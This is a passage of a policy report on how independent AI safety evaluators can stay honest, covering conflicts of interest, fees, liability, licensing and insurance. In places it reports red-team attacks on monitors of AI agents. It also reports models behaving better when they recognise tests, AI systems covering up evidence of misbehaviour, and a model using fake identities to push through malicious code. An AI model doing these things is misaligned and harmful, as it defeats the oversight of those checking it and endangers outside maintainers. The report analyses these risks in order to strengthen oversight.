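Gyges (2026), the harshest critic of these arrangements, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Much of the evidence for this closeness comes from METR itself, which has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that houses some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw, since an accountant could not audit people they had lived with or dated.

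This criticism identifies a problem that the funding figures leave out. Friendships don't appear in financial accounts, and they are harder to give up than a fee. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not hold shares in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally, but METR's social ties would not break those rules.

METR has answered such doubts mostly by disclosing its ties and having unconflicted colleagues review the work, and Gyges credits it for candour. Disclosure helps readers discount a verdict, though they cannot tell by how much they should. The people best able to examine a frontier developer have also often trained, worked or socialised with its staff. Excluding them all would make an evaluator more independent but probably less able to find problems.

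Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. As a small example, METR could report that Anthropic had withdrawn the check on computing power, but it could not insist on doing the check. Anthropic has acknowledged that there are no settled standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, although the AI Evaluator Forum has proposed one, AEF-1.

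The doubts have spread beyond specialist blogs. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) said on the American broadcaster NPR that there were many questions about both the evaluators' independence and their science.

### What developers do with bad news

Honest audits in Gujarat reduced pollution only at factories that had much to fear from the regulator. No comparable regulator backs most of the work AI evaluators do, so they depend on the developer wanting to fix the problems they find.

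Developers sometimes act on what evaluators find. One employee each from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to watch its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones affecting the working system, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. In a similar exercise in March, a METR employee had found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring.

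Security holes are the easiest findings for a company to accept, because they have a clear remedy and the developer has its own reasons to close them. It is less clear what a developer does when an evaluator disagrees with it on a question that could slow the company down. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold. Cotra, writing about METR's larger assessment, went further and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Neither could make Anthropic treat a threshold as crossed.

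Public failures may influence developers more than private criticism does. In September Cotra noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety, after a series of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved. Evaluators may also have influenced those decisions, but much of their advice never becomes public, so it is difficult to credit or blame them.

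### What the tests can miss

Even a fully independent evaluator can only report what its methods detect. When the UK's AI Security Institute described its early evaluations, it considered the science too young to certify a model as safe. The tests have since improved, but the models have changed too. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". This is partly because a test stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. METR listed this problem among the weaknesses of its Anthropic estimate.

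Judging how a model will behave is harder than measuring what it can do. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for finding out whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model well behaved or only taught it to do well on those tests. She thinks people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" in ways the science does not yet support. Her view in September 2026 is close to the institute's early one.

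Models that recognise tests make this worse. In March, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage the company's work. It agreed that the risk was low, but worried that a model might behave better than usual when it knew it was being tested, which would make the evidence weaker than it looked.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a model's ability to recognise tests can matter. Suppose a badly behaved model reveals its bad behaviour in half of the tests that it mistakes for real use. If it recognises no tests, ten independent tests will catch it 99.9 per cent of the time. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those, each test has only a 10 per cent chance of catching it, and ten tests will catch it 65 per cent of the time. If it recognises every test, running more of them will not help. The evaluator then has to make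 the tests more realistic or look for evidence elsewhere, such as in records of how people inside the company use the model. The need for access to such evidence is a strong argument for embedded evaluators.

Those records also have weaknesses. In October, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. It argued that developers should protect the tools for observing AI systems as carefully as their most important security systems.

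Timing also limits a verdict. The UK institute could not properly test the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 safeguards, and METR's results on OpenAI's monitoring apply to the system as it stood on or before 21 July. METR published its verdict on Anthropic's July models on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it covered. METR (2026) also had to write two versions of its March review because Anthropic had revised the document under review, and promised another if the public version differed in any way that affected its opinion.

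Most of these evaluations also assume that the developer cooperates in good faith. METR said that the methods it used in its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in 2025, would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. Embedded staff can check more for themselves, but they still rely on the company to tell them which systems exist and where to look.

### How much a clean record proves

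An evaluator might answer all these doubts by saying that none of the models it passed has caused a disaster. That record would be weak evidence for a long time.

Imagine a careless evaluator that wrongly passes an unsafe model one time in ten. One in ten of those false passes leads to an incident that people trace back to its verdict. Each pass then carries a 1 per cent chance of a traceable incident, and the chance that 20 passes stay clean is

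0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

The careless evaluator therefore has a spotless record after 20 passes 82 per cent of the time. If each of a careful evaluator's passes has a 0.1 per cent chance of spoiling its record, the record is spotless 98 per cent of the time. Someone who initially thought an evaluator was equally likely to be careful or careless should be only about 55 per cent confident that it is careful after 20 clean passes.

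A careless evaluator would have to issue about 300 passes before its chance of a clean record fell below 5 per cent. METR published the eleven pieces of work mentioned at the start of this section in about a year. At that rate, it would need about 27 years to reach 300, even if every piece were a pass. By then the systems it had judged early on would be so different from current ones that those verdicts would be weak evidence of its ability to judge the current ones.

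Underwriters' mistakes show up far more often. In the earlier example based on Chemmanur and Fulghieri's argument, 40 per cent of a careless bank's issues failed. The chance of such a bank selling 20 issues without a failure would be about 1 in 27,000, so investors would soon discover that it was careless.

By the same arithmetic, an evaluator could earn trust sooner by making more predictions that can soon be checked against events, as METR did when it estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It could also let a second team repeat its tests, which would expose mistakes that do no visible harm. Developers sometimes reveal problems in an evaluator's own work. Anthropic reported that, during a test by the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 had used fake identities to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence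 of real-world harm.

Unfavourable verdicts are more informative than clean records, because an evaluator that mainly wanted to please developers would publish few of them. METR has published several, finding Anthropic's argument about automated research inadequate in May, then disputing the company's public wording and objecting to the redactions in November. But in its March, May and November reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. It may have been right each time, but so far it has shown only that it will criticise a developer's reasoning, which is easier than telling a developer that a model the company wants to use is too dangerous.

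## Conditions on fees, repeat dealing and liability

An evaluator that told a developer its model was too dangerous to use might lose its access or its next contract. The basic condition for honesty, *b* ≤ *q*(*V* + *L*), leaves out this risk because it assumes that an evaluator that refuses to give a false pass keeps all its future income. If the condition includes this risk, a valuable reputation can become a reason to be dishonest.

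### When clients punish an honest verdict

Suppose that one client accounts for a share *s* of everything the evaluator stands to gain in future, and that this client leaves after an honest fail with probability *p*. An evaluator that fails the model then expects to keep (1 − *ps*)*V*. If it gives a false pass, it expects *b* + (1 − *q*)*V* − *qL*, as before. Failing the model is at least as good when

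*b* ≤ (*q* − *ps*)*V* + *qL*.

This derivation is original to this report. The gain *b* now excludes the client's future business, which would otherwise be counted twice.

In the earlier example, the evaluator's future income was worth $18 million, a false pass would bring in $1 million, and the exposure probability was 10 per cent. The evaluator stayed honest without any liability. Now suppose the client provides a quarter of that future income and has a 50 per cent chance of leaving after a fail. Each dollar of future income then adds 10 cents to the expected cost of a false pass, but 12.5 cents to the expected cost of an honest fail. The evaluator will be honest only if it would owe at least $14.5 million if a false pass were exposed. If its future income is worth twice as much, the minimum liability rises to $19 million.

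So when clients punish evaluators more reliably than the public finds out about false passes, a more valuable reputation makes it harder for evaluators to be honest. Klein and Leffler's argument that future profit keeps a firm honest applies only to profit that disappointed clients cannot take away. The table changes one number in the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Liability needed for honesty |
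|---|---|
| None | $14.5 million |
| The evaluator's future is worth $36 million | $19 million |
| A side payment raises the gain from a false pass to $2 million | $24.5 million |
| The client's share is 15 per cent | $5.5 million |
| The client's share is 10 per cent | $1 million |
| The client's chance of leaving is 25 per cent | $3.25 million |
| The exposure probability is 20 per cent | None |

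The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured *p* or *q* for AI evaluators. The condition also assumes that the evaluator gains nothing from an honest fail. If publishing the verdict impressed other clients and donors enough to raise the value of the evaluator's future by about 8 per cent, that gain would offset the possible loss of the client, and the evaluator would not need liability to stay honest.

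For an evaluator that takes no fees, *V* consists of future access, grants and influence. Its accounts may understate how much it depends on a developer. If five equally important developers let an unpaid evaluator test their models, it receives no income from them but perhaps a fifth of its access from each. If it has a 50 per cent chance of losing that fifth after a fail, *ps* equals *q* and the value of its reputation drops out of the condition. Donors can replace a lost fee but not lost access to a company's unreleased models.

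### Fees that a developer cannot withdraw

The least controversial rule is that an evaluator's pay must not depend on its verdict. SecureBio, which specialises in evaluating biological risks, follows this rule and asks developers to cover at most the costs of an assessment. The rule removes one source of *b*, but Brundage and colleagues argue that it is not enough because an auditor may still believe that future work or access depends on a favourable finding. A flat fee also leaves *p* and *s* unchanged in the extended condition.

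Paying an evaluator only its costs goes a little further. An evaluator that makes no profit from a developer loses none when the developer leaves, although it may still lose access. But an evaluator that earns no profit from anyone has less to lose by cheating, which is why Klein and Leffler wanted a price above cost. Ideally, an evaluator would be well paid by someone who wants the truth and would stop paying if the evaluator lied.

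Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to developers paying evaluators directly, including payment by insurers or by businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, a pool run by a regulator, and a levy on the industry. They don't yet recommend any of these because there is little evidence on how well they work. In January 2026, though, they called for progress towards alternatives by the end of the year. Anthropic's agreement in September to pay Accenture directly was a move away from that goal.

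The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) gives the most detailed plan for a pool. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign auditors to them. A developer could no longer reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again. Random assignment was also part of the system that reduced false reports in Gujarat.

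Developers can choose whether to join the clearinghouse, and this is its weak point. Suppose five developers each pay a fifth of the fund and one leaves after a bad verdict. If the clearinghouse shares the loss equally, every auditor loses a fifth of its income, including the strict auditor that gave the verdict. That auditor loses as much as it would if it had five equal clients and one left. A developer may be less likely to leave a public scheme than to let a contract lapse, because leaving is more conspicuous, but only a compulsory levy would remove the threat of withdrawal.

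Specialisation also makes assignment harder. Apollo Research, for example, concentrates on deception, and Transluce on methods for examining a model's internals. A clearinghouse that wanted a particular kind of specialist might have only one or two to choose from, so the developer could guess which one it would get.

Whoever controls auditors' funding can also put pressure on them. The Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies and exposed them to more partisan influence. It concludes that Congress should ensure agencies can still oversee private auditors. A sceptic might instead conclude that a federal clearinghouse could punish auditors whose findings embarrassed the government. Fixed rules for assigning work and setting fees would make this harder, and funding from several sources would make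 auditors less dependent on any one of them.

### Jobs, shares and other side payments

The field's main attempt to control conflicts of interest is AEF-1, a standard and checklist that the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, published in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. AEF-1 bars a developer from controlling the evaluator's organisation or finances and requires the evaluator to disclose relevant conflicts.

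In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the AEF-1 standard has many gaps. Its checklist asks whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer or its direct competitors, so it misses people who have just left the developer, recently consulted for it or are considering a job offer from it. When METR assessed Anthropic, METR answered "no" to this question even though a team member had discussed a job there. A former OpenAI employee is credited in METR's earlier pilot, which covered OpenAI, but the pilot's AEF-1 checklist does not mention that person's previous job.

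The clause about control also doesn't stop a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator. OpenAI could control an evaluator that was assessing Anthropic, and the evaluator would only have to disclose any shares that OpenAI held in it, as Goodfire would have to disclose Anthropic's stake when it assesses OpenAI. Bak-Coleman also objects to how AEF-1 treats family and friends, and to donors being able to keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed. In his invented example, an evaluator gives his shares in a developer to his sister, who still works there. Their father finances both organisations, and the sister offers the evaluator a job during the assessment. Bak-Coleman says no specific question in the checklist would catch any of this.

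AEF-1 also contains a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which arguably covers the sister. METR did disclose the job talks, in a separate part of its report. But a general duty depends on the evaluator recognising its own conflict, and a specific question makes an omission easier to prove.

Most of these gaps would be easy to close. Bak-Coleman points out that the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. A similar disclosure from evaluators would let readers see where each had recently worked, without excluding anyone.

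Excluding people is harder, because so few are qualified. In early 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialised workforce was probably a few hundred full-time employees. They recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. If a long period would exclude too many experts, they would let recent employees do narrow technical work under someone else's lead. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, though former employees of private companies may find it hard to sell theirs quickly. These compromises seem sensible as long as the person who signs the verdict has no such ties.

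The AI Evaluator Forum's September 2026 letter goes beyond disclosure. Its signatories want developers to avoid evaluators with which they have "other significant commercial business". This would seem to rule out Accenture as an evaluator for Anthropic, because Accenture is also its customer. Anthropic might keep an evaluator that is a good customer, whatever the quality of its evaluations.

None of the letter's five conditions covers favours to the individual managers who choose an evaluator. Such favours are probably rare now, but they would become more tempting if large consulting firms competed for evaluation contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A rule for evaluators could follow the American rule on spinning, which bans the gift even if no one can prove it was part of a bargain. The rule could forbid evaluators and these managers from giving each other anything of value,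 including job offers during an assessment and for some time afterwards.

### Making it safe to fail a client

Brundage and colleagues report that regulators in other professions typically start to worry about an auditor's independence when one client provides 10 or 15 per cent of the auditor's annual fees. Such limits help because they reduce the liability needed. In the example, cutting a client's share from 25 to 10 per cent reduces it from $14.5 million to $1 million.

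But there are few frontier developers, so an evaluator that works only for them can hardly stay below 10 per cent. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that evaluators could take on other clients. A large consulting firm would meet the limit easily, but a small group of specialists in AI deception might have to spend much of its time on less dangerous systems. A limit on fees also wouldn't reduce evaluators' dependence on developers for access, which is the bigger problem for most current evaluators.

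Fixed terms limit a client's ability to leave. A developer that has to keep an evaluator for three years cannot retaliate until the contract comes up for renewal, and if the contract is not renewable, the evaluator has no further business with that developer to lose. Gujarat had a similar limit, but its auditors still falsified reports, presumably because factories could always hire another lenient firm. A non-renewable term works only if the evaluator's next client does not value leniency either, so an outside party also needs to assign evaluators, or a fund that developers do not control needs to pay them.

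A legal right of access would be the most useful protection for unpaid evaluators. Until they have one, they can treat an unjustified refusal of access as a reason for a less favourable conclusion, as Brundage and colleagues recommend and as financial auditors do when a client withholds evidence. The developer then gains less by keeping the evaluator out of one part of the company. But it can still end the whole engagement, and the evaluator would then have no conclusion to issue.

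Publicity would make it harder for a developer to change auditors shortly after a bad verdict. Brundage and colleagues envisage a public tracker listing each developer's lead auditor and recent audit conclusions, where readers would notice such a change. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for several evaluators at each developer and wants them to publish their disagreements. It also asks for a time limit on redactions and direct access to the company's board. With that access, evaluators could take an unfavourable finding to people who can act on it while the developer was still arguing about what to publish.

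The letter asks for funding that would make evaluators confident they can stay in business after an unflattering finding. It has no enforcement mechanism, and several of its signatories run evaluators that would benefit from its conditions. This does not make the conditions wrong, since honest evaluators need protection too, but developers might fairly ask what evaluators would commit to in return.

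One answer would be to check the evaluators. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a non-profit that works on auditing AI developers. Its director, Miles Brundage, and his coauthors want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that has inspected American financial auditors since the Enron scandal. The new body would set standards, inspect auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest it could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. In the example, doubling the exposure probability to 20 per cent removes the need for any liability, even if client pressure stays the same. Brundage and colleagues also support bounties for whistleblowers, who could expose facts that a company kept from both auditors.

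A second auditor is a weaker check if it has close ties to the first. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum are deeply intertwined with the AI industry and with charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into AI safety. For instance, a METR board member was once a founding adviser at Transluce. Shared friends and donors don't prove that one evaluator would cover for another, and people who care about AI risk have a motive to expose a false pass. But someone who depends on the same small community for their next job may hesitate to accuse a colleague. It would therefore help if people outside that community did some of the repeat audits. They could include academics, whom Brundage and colleagues propose training for auditing work.

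### Who could sue an evaluator?

A developer might sue an evaluator over an unfavourable verdict. Brundage and colleagues worry that an auditor could be sued after an honest finding caused a public backlash or a fall in the developer's share price. The risk of such a lawsuit makes honesty more expensive for the evaluator. If an honest fail in the example also carried a 10 per cent chance of a lawsuit costing $5 million, the liability needed to prevent a false pass would rise from $14.5 million to $19.5 million.

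A proposed legal safe harbour would protect auditors who work in good faith, follow established practice and handle sensitive information responsibly. It would also stop developers from suspending their accounts. Companies could promise much of this in their contracts now, without waiting for a law. Brundage and colleagues want the protection to be narrow enough that the developer or the auditor is always liable for any harm.

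People harmed by a model might sue the evaluator that wrongly passed it. They would usually have no contract with the evaluator, and courts have long hesitated to let people without a contract sue certifiers. In the 1931 case *Ultramares v. Touche*, the American judge Benjamin Cardozo feared exposing accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". That worry applies even more to the evaluator of an AI model with hundreds of millions of users.

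Courts have nonetheless held some certifiers liable to people who never hired them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* presents the TÜV organisations, German inspection bodies that began by inspecting steam boilers, as a guide to building trusted institutions before a disaster. One of them, TÜV Rheinland, had certified the quality controls of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. After years of conflicting judgments, a Paris appeals court held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent towards women who received the implants. TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it. An AI evaluator misled by a developer would say the same, so a court would need to decide how much checking the evaluator should have done.

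Holding evaluators liable is difficult while the science is unsettled. A court can ask whether an accountant counted the stock, but there is no agreed way to show that a model will not undermine its developer. Evaluators could reduce the uncertainty by stating exactly what they tested and what they are vouching for. An evaluator that published only a measurement should not be liable as if it had certified the whole model.

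Most evaluators are also too small to pay for a catastrophe. In early 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. If an evaluator has only $5 million, a $10 billion judgment deters it no more than a $5 million one. In the example, $5 million is not enough to keep the evaluator honest unless the exposure probability rises from 10 to about 14 per cent. Raising that probability is probably easier than finding an evaluator with another $10 million to lose.

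Larger liabilities might drive evaluators away. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to turn down the highest-risk systems if their possible losses are out of proportion to their fees. An evaluator could buy insurance, but that reduces what it has to lose unless the insurer checks its work or makes it pay part of each claim.

The effect of liability also depends on what evaluators are liable for. An evaluator that has to pay whenever a model it passed causes harm may become too cautious, as rating agencies seem to have done after the Dodd–Frank Act. Fear of displeasing clients currently pushes evaluators toward leniency. As other reforms remove that pressure, heavy liability for wrong verdicts becomes less necessary and more likely to produce needless warnings. Making evaluators liable for careless or dishonest work, while protecting good-faith findings whether the model passes or fails,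 avoids most of this problem.

### An evaluation in a prospectus

Investors might also sue. Bak-Coleman calls METR's November study the "pre-IPO assessment of Anthropic", and a company selling shares would like to show investors that outsiders have examined its models.

Section 11 of the US Securities Act already lets investors sue experts, as well as underwriters, over false statements in a company's offering documents. The expert's professional authority must support the statement, and the expert must have agreed to be named as having prepared or certified it. An evaluator is therefore unlikely to become liable under Section 11 just because a company mentions its published work. To quote or summarise a report as an expert's work, the company normally needs the expert's written consent.

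Suppose Anthropic's prospectus quoted METR's opinion that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low, and METR had consented. METR would be responsible for that opinion but not for the rest of the prospectus, and it would have a due-diligence defence like an underwriter's. An opinion is not a false statement just because it is wrong, but the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an honest opinion can mislead investors if it leaves out important facts about how the speaker reached it. An evaluator whose key evidence is redacted would have to be careful about such omissions.

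The underwriters might welcome METR's consent, because they have a lighter duty to check statements certified by experts, just as they do with audited accounts. Some of the responsibility would therefore move from a large bank to a small non-profit. METR would have strong reason to refuse, as the rating agencies did when they faced the same liability.

Even if an evaluator consented and a false pass then led to a serious accident, shareholders might have a claim under Section 11, but injured people who had bought no shares would not. Securities liability might therefore make evaluators more careful about claims that affect the share price, but do much less to make them careful about risks to everyone else.

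### Licensed private verifiers

Several American bills would turn voluntary evaluation into a licensed trade. The government would set safety goals and license independent verification organisations (IVOs), which would compete to certify developers. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets", and the non-profit Fathom has written model legislation based on the policy analyst Dean Ball's version. Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than legislators and can update their standards faster.

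The FRONTIER Act is the main federal version. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and its requirements depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The largest developers would have to hire licensed IVOs, which would report to federal overseers. OpenAI supports the bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

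AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five IVOs, Virginia is studying the model, and a California bill, SB 813, failed. The essay's main criticism is that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers under these schemes.

Fathom argues in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that developers currently grade their own work and that IVOs would provide an independent "crash test". This is a reasonable argument for IVOs over no outside check at all. A licence also gives the verifier something to lose that only the government, not the developer, can take away. But a developer that dislikes a verdict could move to another licensed verifier, and this becomes easier as the number of verifiers grows. The rating agencies' experience gives little reason to expect competition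 for clients to raise standards.

Legal protection for developers that pass makes the problem worse. *Liability for Misuse of Models* explains that under Ball's proposal, a developer that opted in and met a licensed body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. SB 813 would also have offered a liability shield. A certificate that blocks lawsuits is worth far more than one that only reassures customers, so a developer could afford a much larger side payment to get it. If the gain from a false pass in the example rose from $1 million to $5 million, the liability needed would rise from $14.5 million to $54.5 million.

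Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad liability shield in exchange for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. Connecticut's certificates are less dangerous because they would help a company in court without protecting it completely. A better bill would let the regulator assign the verifier and publish every verdict, and would stop a developer from replacing a verifier that had just failed it. LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries are considering mandatory audits, so legislators will have many more chances to adopt such rules.

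### Making developers buy insurance

AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance as an alternative. The insurer would have to pay if the model caused harm, so it would have a financial reason to assess the model accurately. An evaluator working for the insurer would have little reason to fear losing its client by honestly failing a model. An insurer that kept paying claims on models the evaluator had passed would look for another evaluator. A developer could still shop around for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would bear the losses.

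Insurers may also take more care than their customers would. The Institute for Law and AI gives the example of fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours' houses. The owner has little reason to consider that benefit, but a company that insures the whole street saves money on every house.

Insurers do not yet understand the risks of AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that they cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers learned to price that risk without building the means to verify customers' security. AI insurance would need that verification most of all. Some insurers are trying to avoid the business. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports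 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked the government for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots.

Supporters of compulsory insurance can reply that it would force insurers to learn about the risks, by hiring evaluators and requiring access as a condition of the policy. That seems plausible for common harms, such as a faulty medical answer, because insurers would see many claims. It is less plausible for a catastrophe that has never happened. Brundage and colleagues likewise expect insurance to work best for the ordinary risks of using AI, not for the uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

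An insurer also cares only about losses it has to pay. If a policy covers $1 billion, the insurer has no more reason to prevent an accident that causes $50 billion of harm than one that causes $1 billion. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests covering larger losses with catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a separate fund and receive a regular return from the developer, but they lose the money if a defined disaster happens. Regulators could make developers carry a minimum amount of such cover, as they do for nuclear plants.

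Bond investors would then want good evaluations, and the price of the bonds would give the public a rough measure of how worried the investors were. But the price would reflect only the disasters named in the contract. Investors could also be wrong for years without finding out, so their confidence would be weak evidence that a model was safe.

### Evaluation by governments

Government evaluators don't need fees from developers and can hire more people than most non-profits. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in early 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues. Governments can also see classified information about weapons and cyberattacks, which helps with some of the most important tests.

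Government institutes may still want a favourable answer, because a government that hopes to attract AI companies, or has just bought a developer's models, has reasons to avoid a damaging verdict. Suing a government is often difficult, so the threat of liability may do little to counter these incentives. A government institute also depends on the developer's goodwill for access, as METR does, unless a law grants it.

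Governments may be more useful doing what nobody else can, such as compelling access, collecting a levy and repeating other evaluators' tests. A government team could repeat tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, even if it lacked the staff to evaluate every model itself.

The European Union has moved partway towards requiring outside evaluation. Developers that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to independent external evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Brundage and colleagues report that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026. For those that sign, much depends on who counts as qualified. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop on this question. A developer can choose a friendly evaluator if the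 Commission sets the standard for independence too low, but may be able to say truthfully that it could not find a qualified one if the standard is very high while the field is still small.
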